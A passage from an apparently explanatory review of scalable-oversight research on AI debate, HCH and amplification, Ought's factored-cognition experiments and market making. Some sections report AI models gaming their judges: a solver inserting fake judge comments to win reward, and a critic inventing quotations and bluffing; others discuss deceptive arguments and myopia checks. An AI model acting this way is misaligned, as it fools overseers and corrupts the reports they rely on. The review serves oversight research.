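Nearly all of the benefit comes from the critic's first message. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which each extra exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. How well debate appears to do also depends on what it is compared with. In mathematics with the gpt-oss models, debate beats consultancy by 0.746 to 0.682, but the judge scores 0.750 when it sees only the solution. Debate looks good against consultancy there because the proposer's defence misleads the judge.

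The judges also relied heavily on the critic. On code, the stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's answers without checking them.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. He also worried that the scoring favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results using a measure on which random guessing scores zero, and all five gains remained. They accepted that the debate was not adversarial. The 2018 proposal also let both players choose the same answer, so in that respect their design is closer to it than are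 the experiments that assign one debater a wrong answer to defend.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative to debate. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In standard debate, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could switch sides. Weak AI judges averaged 49.2% accuracy after debate and 62.1% after cooperation. They reached 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two models, and 19.6% with no help.

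Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random, which would have been right half the time. But the cooperative result is weak evidence about oversight. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time. A judge who always sided with the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the methods. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, whereas debate is meant to work when one of them is not. The advantage of cooperation also disappeared with stronger judges.

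### A success that shrank

Deference to the model may also explain part of an earlier success. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an AI model while answering difficult questions, and found that people and model together did better than either alone. This method was simpler than debate, but the result seemed to show that a person could get reliable help from an unreliable model just by questioning it.

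*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.52 messages, against 5.60 for those who answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. This fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. Someone who does this can be more accurate than both an unaided person and the model without ever catching the model in a mistake. The strategy stops providing oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything.

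The pattern does not prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in the reading-comprehension half of the original study, where people could rarely know the answer themselves because they had too little time to read the story. The earlier measurement is still valid, but it is weaker evidence that questioning a model works.

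Recchia and colleagues also ran a small test with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a one-turn debate reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. One exchange with an old model is a weak test of debate, but the comparison with the model alone is useful, because a method that cannot beat trusting the model has not yet been shown to provide oversight.

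### Training with debate

All of these experiments leave the debaters' training unchanged. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. A judge who does well against a model's ordinary arguments may do badly after the model has had thousands of rounds to learn what fools her.

A 2023 progress update from Anthropic reported that an early attempt at debate training did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Both studies used questions about stories and assigned each debater a side, so they tested whether training makes debates more informative, not whether it improves a model's own answers.

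In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the second question in August with competition-style mathematics problems. A Gemini model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

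Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, she did this in almost every solution. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the true answers.

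Avoiding the later decline matters more than the gain of about two percentage points, because on a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Two other changes, having the judge compare pairs of solutions and making Alice write in numbered steps, made things worse.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticisms. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default. They mention a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics in which accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

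Bob's behaviour is the main reason not to treat this as evidence of safe training. One of his prompts told him to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but in training he learned to quibble with solutions whether or not they were right. Against a weaker judge he invented quotations and bluffed. Because one model played both parts, the training that improved its mathematics also gave it practice in misleading the judge. That might not matter to a developer who used only Alice's answers, but debate was meant to produce an honest model.

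In one experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test, and it did not involve a model that had developed aims of its own.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training that takes less compute. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, and calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful attempts. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the best criticisms had no measurable benefit, though Arcadia tested only 28 questions in its main analysis and may have missed a small one. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, however, an untrained critic was no better than no critic. The two findings are compatible if a fixed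 critic is enough against mild selection but fails once the solver has trained against it for long enough.

A newer version of the 2018 pixel game suggests another explanation for debate's benefit. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where one agent chooses all the pixels. To vary how hard each agent tried to win, they used quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the better moves instead of always taking the best one. When the judge could not learn, stronger consultants misled it more, and consultancy's accuracy fell on all six sets of images, while debate's stayed roughly level. But debate never beat a consultant that chose pixels at random by more than 2.9%, and when the judge could learn from the games, debate and consultancy did about equally well.

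So the opponent mainly limited the damage a skilled persuader could do. That would be valuable in training, but it differs from the benefit in the PSPACE argument, where debate lets a judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. Kenton and colleagues' results fit either explanation, since accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved.

### Repairs to the theory

Theorists have meanwhile tried to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the right answer has the higher expected reward even when it can do only limited computation. An honest debater therefore doesn't need more computing power than a dishonest one to win.

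Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a response to obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to check.

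In the earlier example of 100 steps with one hidden flaw, the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. At 99.9% per step, that chance would be about 90%. Because tiny errors in the estimates can change the result, the theory's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences. Nobody knows how many important arguments meet that condition.

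Guan and Hou tested the method on questions about long texts, starting from a one-billion-parameter model. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to expose the estimator's mistakes. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the models learn in training, and they argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. Still, a model this small is a poor test, since the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability in runs without training.

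*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) gives a theoretical reason to take the mismatch seriously. The guarantee can fail if each debater tries to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the debater who responds may lose every round whatever it does, so all its strategies, including useless ones, count as equally good. In the same example, debate makes few mistakes if the debaters minimise regret, which is how much worse they did than they could have done. A training method therefore has to reward the right quantity, and a theorem about ideal players does not show that a given method does so.

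### How debate fits the cohort's rules

None of these experiments let the two models inspect each other's internals, as Hubinger's version does, so debate counts as partly supported. It also counts as having failed a test of a stated assumption, because obfuscated arguments showed that a lie can be easier to tell than to refute. A defender could reply that Irving and colleagues presented the assumption as something to test in each setting, and that newer versions of debate are meant to restore it. But the success of those later versions would not show that the 2018 assumption was right.

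There is good evidence that debate helps judges at test time when the debaters have information the judge lacks, and mixed evidence when they don't. The evidence on training is much narrower. Training with debate kept one model's mathematics accurate under a weaker judge, on problems whose answers researchers could look up. No experiment has yet shown that it makes a model honest when people cannot check the answers.

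## What happened to HCH, the imagined tree of humans consulting humans?

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an imagined tree of people who each answer a question by putting sub-questions to further copies of the tree. The people in it would follow every line of argument, whereas the judge in a debate follows only one, down to a point she can check. Nobody could build HCH, but five of the thirteen proposals in the cohort use amplification, a way of training an AI system to behave like such a tree.

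*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. So Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Paul Christiano thought this was the best precise definition anyone had found of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

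Let H(q, M) be the answer a person gives to question q when she can consult M. HCH is an M for which M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

HCH is appealing because a model can learn to imitate short pieces of human work. Examples of what people do in ten minutes are much easier to collect than examples of what they do in ten years. Christiano hoped that enough short pieces, properly arranged, would add up to work no single person could do, while each piece remained something a sensible person would do.

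### One question, worked down the tree

Ought, a nonprofit that studied this idea, explained it with a multiplication problem. In its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each worker has 15 minutes, and the top worker gets the question "What is 351 × 5019?"

Suppose she finds this too hard. She asks three other workers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. The worker who gets 300 × 5019 asks someone else for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057 and adds two zeros. The first worker then adds the three answers, 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019, and gets 1,761,669. None of the workers below her needed to know that the original question was 351 × 5019.

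If she forgets the 1 when she splits up 351, she gets 1,756,650, even though everyone below her has calculated correctly. Ought's taxonomy also includes failures that no worker can notice, because each does something reasonable and none sees the whole. Workers could inspect the finished tree for such failures, but they would have to do that in small pieces too, which may be hard for the same reason the original problem was.

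Some questions involve more material than a worker can read, so Ought let messages contain pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can open a pointer to read the data or pass the pointer on unopened. With pointers, a tree of people can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

The same method could apply to less mechanical work. A mathematician might decide that she could prove a conjecture if she had three smaller results, and ask for a proof of each. Someone choosing where to buy a house could send copies of herself to look at safety, prices or walkability in each of hundreds of neighbourhoods. Other copies would combine these findings into a verdict on each neighbourhood and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs.

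### Why sub-questions must get smaller

Suppose someone asks a worker for 100 + 100. She notices that this is 2 × 100 and passes that question on. The next worker knows that doubling a number means adding it to itself, so he asks for 100 + 100. Both steps are correct, but the two questions repeat forever and no one computes the sum.

The equation that defines HCH has the same problem. If each worker passes back the answer she receives, the equation requires only that the two questions have the same answer. Both answers could be 200, but they could also be 7. A commenter on Christiano's post worried about stranger solutions, such as an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that when questions can lead back to themselves, HCH has a class of solutions, and that ruling out a bad one would take work.

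Another commenter suggested that workers should pass on only questions smaller than their own, by some measure that can't shrink forever. Such a measure is easy to find for arithmetic, but it is harder to say what would count as a smaller version of "Is this business plan sound?"

Ought's taxonomy instead gives the tree a fixed number of calls, which workers divide among their sub-questions. This guarantees that the tree stops, but it may stop without an answer. With a limit of 1,000 calls, the circular addition would use them all and still have no total.

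### From the tree to a trained model

Amplification builds up to this tree one level at a time by repeatedly training a model to match the answers a person gives with the model's help.

Suppose training works perfectly. Model 0 imitates a person working alone. Model 1 imitates a person who can consult model 0, so it answers as a two-level tree would. Model 2 imitates a person who can consult model 1, which adds a third level, and each further round adds another. If this process converges, the final model answers just as a person consulting it would, which is the definition of HCH. Hubinger calls this kind of training imitative amplification and describes HCH as its limit.

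One commenter asked Christiano what a ten-level tree could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. A full tree of that size has 1,111,111,111 people doing about three million years of work, but in theory training would reach it in about ten rounds. Christiano guessed that the tree could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. In the last comment of the exchange, the commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical person in the tree would be doing.

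No finite amount of training reaches the limit, and a real model will imitate people imperfectly in every round. Christiano also noted that a trained version of HCH can't be more capable than the learning method used to build it, and might be less capable. He suspected that a version trained to win the person's approval could match its learning method, while one trained to predict the person probably couldn't. But people sometimes approve of bad answers, and a model trained on approval can learn to exploit this. Imitation was attractive largely because it avoids that problem.

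Amplification therefore rests on three assumptions. The first is the factored cognition hypothesis, that hard thinking can be split into small tasks done by workers who each see little of the whole. The second is that a tree of careful, well-meaning people would itself be safe. The third is that training can get close enough to the ideal tree to keep its good qualities. Any of these could be false while the others are true, and most of the experiments have studied the first.

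### Would a tree of good people be a good tree?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested the recursive acronym HCH, but he did not think the plan would work. In 2018, MIRI published his objections with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky argued that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He compared it to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. The person can't use the conversation to order a meal he would like, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, a worker can apply her good intentions only to what she understands, so they can't guide the system's thinking if it happens in the way thousands of small messages fit together.

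Yudkowsky proposed Hessian-free optimization as a test case. It is a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives and has no simple everyday metaphor. The workers in his example start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop working forever. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method unless they were executing the steps of some powerful AI program they didn't understand. Ought's pointers show that a tree could execute such a program, but the tree would then be only as safe as the program.

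Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the principle that good parts make a good whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimization, meaning a search for whatever scores best, including answers that fool the person scoring them. He planned to start with weak agents that did no harmful searching and combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing such searches. He accepted that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful search together. He thought whether they would need to depended on how well thinking can be split up, and he wanted to settle that question by experiment.

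They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky saw its appeal. It is easy to check that a program trained to solve a Rubik's Cube does so, but much harder to check that it isn't also doing something else, such as sending out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. But exact imitation is harder than doing a job well. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that a system able to imitate people exactly would already be dangerously intelligent, so developers would need to solve the safety problem before they could start.

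Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He intended to use imperfect imitators and have a stronger, amplified system inspect each new model's thinking for harmful aims. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him such oversight was impossible. The proposal's safety therefore depends heavily on tools for looking inside models, as does the safety of Hubinger's versions.

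The size of the tree creates another risk. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores her task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some alarming claim. If the claim is catchy enough, the worker above passes it on, and so does the next. In a tree of a billion people, a one-in-a-million lapse happens a thousand times. The claims that reach the top would be the ones people were most likely to repeat, even if everyone was trying to help. Hubinger hoped that careful instructions would prevent this, since the designers control what the people in the tree do. That is plausible for lapses that someone anticipated.

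### Can people split up problems?

In 2022, in a post he described as deliberately one-sided, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that organizations constantly try to divide thinking among people who each know part of the problem, that they do it badly, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows this. He thought there were few clean places to divide a problem, where neither side needs to know much about the other. Carmakers have found such divisions for building cars, but nobody has a general method for finding new ones.

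Wentworth gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what she wants, the lawyer knows the law, and both are honest. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them together. The owner can't solve this by asking someone else to choose the lawyer, because if she can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, she probably can't tell who is good at spotting frauds.

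Others defended HCH by pointing out how it differs from a company. The researcher Wei Dai, himself sceptical of HCH, noted that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organizations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had seen the same trouble at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. He said that prices and incentives also carry information, so organizations would need something like them even if everybody wanted the same thing.

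Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that copies of a single model could learn an elaborate way of working together once and then all use it, whereas a company has to train each employee. He added that 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate a tree of about 2<sup>100</sup> workers, far larger than any human organization. Wentworth saw no reason to expect a larger bureaucracy to work better.

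Experience with companies is good evidence that dividing up thinking is inefficient. It is weaker evidence that it's impossible, because companies stop dividing work once doing so is no longer profitable, and a tree of copied models could tolerate far more waste. But companies also have an advantage that HCH would lack. People on a design team spend months talking and come to understand much of each other's work. One commenter on Wentworth's post, who had been on many such teams, often found that the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. He thought a project that replaced ten engineers with a hundred people, each working a tenth of the time, would collapse. HCH workers would have even less time than that, so they couldn't build the shared understanding that ordinary teams depend on.

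### The whole loop, with programs instead of people

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran amplification from start to finish on five kinds of algorithmic problem, including finding the shortest route through a network, with a simple program in place of the human expert. Another task was finding where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find the item's position after 64 shuffles, the program could pose two subquestions, first where the item would be after 32 shuffles and then where 32 more would move it from there.

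The model wasn't given the correct answers. It learned from how the program combined the model's own answers to easier questions. It still learned to solve the problems, at most modestly more slowly than a model that learned from correct answers.

This is direct evidence for the training assumption. A model can build on its own earlier answers over many rounds without its mistakes ruining the result. But the researchers chose problems with known, exact ways of splitting them, so the experiment couldn't test whether people can find such splits for questions about law or strategy. Finding a shortest route also gives a model little room to act on bad motives.

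### Ought's first experiments with people

Ought tested whether people could split questions into sub-questions, without using models. According to its progress update that winter, it ran seven one-hour sessions in late 2018 with software called Mosaic. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In most sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each person saw one small part of the tree and usually had 90 seconds to answer a sub-question or split it further.

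Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought thought they could have answered many more with extra time. It also concluded that 90-second limits made people frantic and that it would be better to limit how much they could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters. Overall, Ought said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

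By those figures, the work took roughly twelve times as long. In amplification, this overhead falls mainly on training, because the finished model is supposed to answer in one step what took a whole group to work out. But it also makes human experiments expensive, which helps explain why Ought never got to large trees.

A second project had people work in a chain instead of a tree. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 programmers tried 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person, who had not seen the problem before. The chains solved four of the 40 puzzles.

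Wentworth treated the relay as a clear failure. A participant had told him that people spent their turns catching up on the notes, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. The published account describes similar trouble, including a chain of 41 people that failed, probably because of a bug in a single line that nobody found in ten minutes. But it also reports a puzzle that three players solved quickly by building on each other's work. One player recalled getting furthest when his predecessors had left a small, clear task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

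Four out of 40 is a poor measure of the method. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. Fifteen puzzles had only about five turns or fewer. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles even working alone. Before anyone played, Shah had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long by relay, though he thought a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

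### Checking arguments one step at a time

In its last major experiment with people, Ought had them check arguments instead of solving problems. Checking is easier, and both amplification and debate depend on people being able to do it. The experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined it.

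Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to be sound. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. Their analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 claims.

The table compares three versions of the arguments. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

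| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Participants could sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones without seeing the whole. But the researchers picked the passing mark for each row after seeing the data. When they tried other passing marks on the longest arguments, accuracy dropped as low as 0.55, little better than calling every claim false. The difference between the two lower rows is also too small to mean much, which is a serious gap in the evidence because HCH depends on deeper trees doing things that shallow ones can't.

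Participants often disagreed widely about the same step, although no argument had more than a handful of steps. With this much disagreement, a rule that rejects an argument for one weak step can reject many sound arguments. If people pass each sound step 81% of the time, independently, an argument with four sound steps survives only 43% of the time. Adding more steps would lower that rate further unless the individual judgments became more reliable.

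Some of the mistakes were systematic. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations describing the characters as "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Elsewhere the review made it clear that they were older, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to correct the impression. In another case, the sub-claims seemed to support the main claim but left out a crucial part of it, and the judges didn't notice.

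These cases resemble Yudkowsky's objection on a small scale, because the error lay in how the parts related to the whole. They don't show that the problem is unavoidable. Ought proposed letting the second expert explain an objection instead of only quoting the review, which might have fixed both examples. Ought also listed the study's weaknesses, including that its own employees had written the claims and arguments and knew the experiment's purpose.

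### Summarizing whole books

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied a similar idea to summarizing books, a task with a more obvious way to split it up. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarized short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing example summaries and comparing the model's attempts. They never had to read the whole book, because they could read the model's earlier summaries instead.

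People who had read the books then rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. Around 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, about the average for a summary written by a person, and around 15% scored five. Many of the model's summaries read more like lists of events than accounts of a story.

This was a considerable achievement in 2021, when the model couldn't have read a novel in one go. It also showed that people can supervise a task too long for them to check directly. But the order of the pages determined the split, so neither the people nor the model had to work out how to divide the book. The summaries were also weak, as one would expect if every part is missing something important. A detail in chapter two may matter only because of what happens in chapter twenty, and whoever summarizes chapter two can't know that.

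### Decomposition with modern models

Better models have made it much cheaper to fill a tree with workers. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They had several calls to a small model vote on each move, with each call handling only that move, and threw out answers that seemed unreliable, such as excessively long ones. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

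A simplified calculation shows why voting helps so much. A model that gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time has practically no chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. If the model instead keeps answering at each step until one move is three votes ahead of the other, and its mistakes are independent, the wrong move wins about one time in a billion. The system then finishes without an error about 99.9% of the time.

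This answers one common worry about HCH, that small errors must pile up in a very large tree, but it doesn't help with mistakes the workers share. Ten copies of one model that all misread a film review the same way will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The researchers also gave the model a rule for choosing each move, so the experiment did not test whether a model or a person could find the right way to split a new problem.

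Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab introduced the same year, come closer to testing that. The system stores a long text outside the model. The model can write code to search the text and call copies of itself to read selected parts, so the model determines how the work is divided. On one test that required comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% by itself and 58% with this method.

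So a model can find useful ways to split some problems without a person designing them. But in these experiments the copies could not call further copies, so the tree was only two levels deep. Searching a long document is also easier to divide than inventing a theory. And the model at the top had learned its abilities through ordinary training. Its success gives no reason to think that a tree of such models would be safe, or that training a model to imitate the tree would preserve that safety.

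Ought returned to decomposition once it had language models to use. In 2023, Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought split questions about scientific papers into steps, looked for the steps that went wrong, and redesigned them. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. The researchers chose the steps themselves, but they had known answers to check against and could revise the steps many times, whereas a person in HCH would have to split a question correctly when nobody knows its answer.

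### Why Ought moved on

Ought finished its experiments on judging arguments around the end of 2019 and turned to forecasting. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced Elicit, then a tool for making and sharing predictions. Ought called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thought to machines more generally. It still thought exceeding human performance would probably require something like factored cognition or debate, which it described as "yet unproven".

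Elicit later became a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. Ought's list of announcements, *Updates*, also has an entry for a library for building factored cognition programs with language models. The last entry reports that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in venture funding.

Ought went on to publish software for using its central idea, which an organization that had refuted the idea would not normally do. But Ought had also said it wanted to show that accuracy improves as arguments get deeper, and it published no later study with people that showed this. Wentworth recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano saying he would go back to more foundational research. By 2022, Christiano was doing such research. This may mean he thought the experiments had failed, but the account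 of the conversation is one critic's memory, and people change direction for many reasons.

Evans (2020) announced the film-review study on the forum LessWrong, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment plans based on factored cognition. Two years later, his question was still the only comment on the page.

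Under the cohort's rules, the best label for imitative amplification is "tried only in weakened form". The 2018 experiment ran the full training loop but used programs in place of people and problems that were easy to split. Ought used people but trained no model on their work. A reader could argue for "supported in part" because the training loop worked, but the proposal needed it to work with human judgment on questions that people can't answer alone. Recursive reward modelling has a stronger case for partial support. In the book experiment, people gave useful feedback on summaries of long texts with the model's help, which is the central part of that proposal. Ought's mixed results don't justify calling the factored cognition hypothesis false, and whether experiments that small could have refuted it is a separate question.

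## What was market making, and what did its first tests show?

Market making is a way of training a model to predict what a person would conclude about a question after hearing every argument that could change her mind. Hubinger proposed it in *AI safety via market making* (2020) as a variation on debate. One model, M, predicts what the person will conclude, and another, Adv, makes the arguments that will shift M's prediction the most. After training, developers discard Adv and ask M their questions.

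### How the training works

For a yes-or-no question, the procedure has five steps.

1. M reads the question and gives the probability that the person will answer yes at the end.
2. Adv writes an argument meant to move M's prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. M reads the question and the argument, then predicts again.
4. Adv and M continue until M's prediction stops changing or they run out of rounds.
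5. The person reads the question and all the arguments, and gives her own probability, h.

Training then gives each model a loss for each round, which is a number it tries to make as small as possible. If p<sub>t</sub> is M's prediction in round t, the losses are:

M's loss = −h log p<sub>t</sub> − (1 − h) log(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)

Adv's loss = −|p<sub>t+1</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>|

M does best when its prediction equals the person's final answer, while Adv does best when M's next prediction is far from its previous one. The last round has no next prediction, so the person's answer can take its place.

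Suppose the question is whether an old bridge is safe to reopen, and the person finally settles on 0.60. Three invented rounds might go like this:

| Round | M's prediction | Adv's argument | M's loss | Adv's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Inspectors found rust on two main girders | 0.696 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | The rust is on the surface, and the girders have lost hardly any thickness | 0.865 | −0.35 |
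| 3 | 0.65 | The inspectors could not reach one of the supports | 0.678 | −0.05 |

M did worst in round 2, when it predicted as if no reply to the rust would follow. M is trained to predict the person's final answer, so it should have allowed for the reply. Predicting 0.60 would have given it the lowest possible loss in any round, 0.673. With enough training, M should predict 0.60 at the start, before Adv has argued anything, and a user would get the conclusion of a long argument without having to read it.

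Hubinger also described a version for open questions, since a yes or no has limited use. Here M assigns a probability to every answer the person might write, and its loss is −log of the probability it assigned to her actual answer. Adv's loss is −KL(new prediction || old prediction), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the old probabilities fit the new ones.

### Where the market comes in

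In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 50 cents suggests a 50% chance. Suppose a trader with $100 can influence the event. If she can raise its chance to 80%, she should first buy 200 shares at that price, which will then be worth $160 on average. If she can lower its chance to 10%, she should first bet against it, and will get back $180 on average. In general, a trader with budget B who can move the probability from the market price p to q expects to get back B × max(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p)), so she wants to move the probability as far from the price as she can.

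If the price holds steady while such traders look for ways to move it, they have probably run out of ways. If the event is "the person answers yes" and the traders' actions are arguments, a steady price estimates what the person would believe after hearing all the arguments, including ones nobody has made yet. M sets the price, and Adv trades against it.

Hubinger thought this might come closer to a person's considered opinion than debate does, because debate presents only the best cases for two answers. He accepted that market making shares one of debate's weaknesses. If people find a false argument more convincing than any true one, even after hearing all the replies, M will learn to predict the false belief.

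### Why each model must ignore the future

Both models have to be myopic, meaning that each minimizes only its loss in the current round. Suppose M's prediction is 0.50 and Adv has a proof that would raise it to 1. A myopic Adv presents the proof immediately and gains 0.50. An Adv that maximized its total gain across rounds could first use a misleading argument to lower the prediction to 0.20 and then present the proof, for a gain of 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10.

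An older idea had run into this problem. The researcher Katja Grace had suggested getting the truth from a liar by paying him whenever his information changed your mind. Paul Christiano eventually decided this wouldn't work, because a liar who planned ahead would split his information into tiny pieces to collect more payments.

Another reason M needs to be myopic is that its predictions can affect what the people who consult it come to believe. If M planned ahead, it might steer them towards beliefs that are easy to predict.

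Hubinger considered this requirement an advantage because he thought nearly every proposal needed some kind of myopia and that market making needed the kind easiest to check. A debater has to plan several moves ahead to win the current debate but must not care about later debates, so an inspector would have to work out how far ahead it plans. In market making, the inspector would only have to check whether a model plans ahead at all.

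He had no working inspection method, though. He suggested letting the person consult M, asking her how likely it was that M was not being myopic, and adding her answer to M's loss. Adv would get the same check, also with M's help. This is relaxed adversarial training again, so market making depends on a method that researchers have tried only in easier forms. It also requires M to be good at answering questions about its own thinking.

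To deter Adv from lying, Hubinger also proposed saving a copy of Adv with each argument it wrote. In the next round, Adv could question or inspect the copy for evidence that the argument was deceptive. Exposing a lie would swing M's prediction back, and Adv is rewarded for moving that prediction. Once M's predictions accounted for this exposure, lies would no longer move them, so lying would earn Adv no reward. But this works only on lies that questioning or inspection can reveal, and inspection would need transparency tools that can recognise deception.

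### Adding up a list of numbers

In the comments, one critic argued that market making could not take a person as far beyond her own abilities as debate could. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, whereas the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion herself, from arguments whose source she has no reason to trust.

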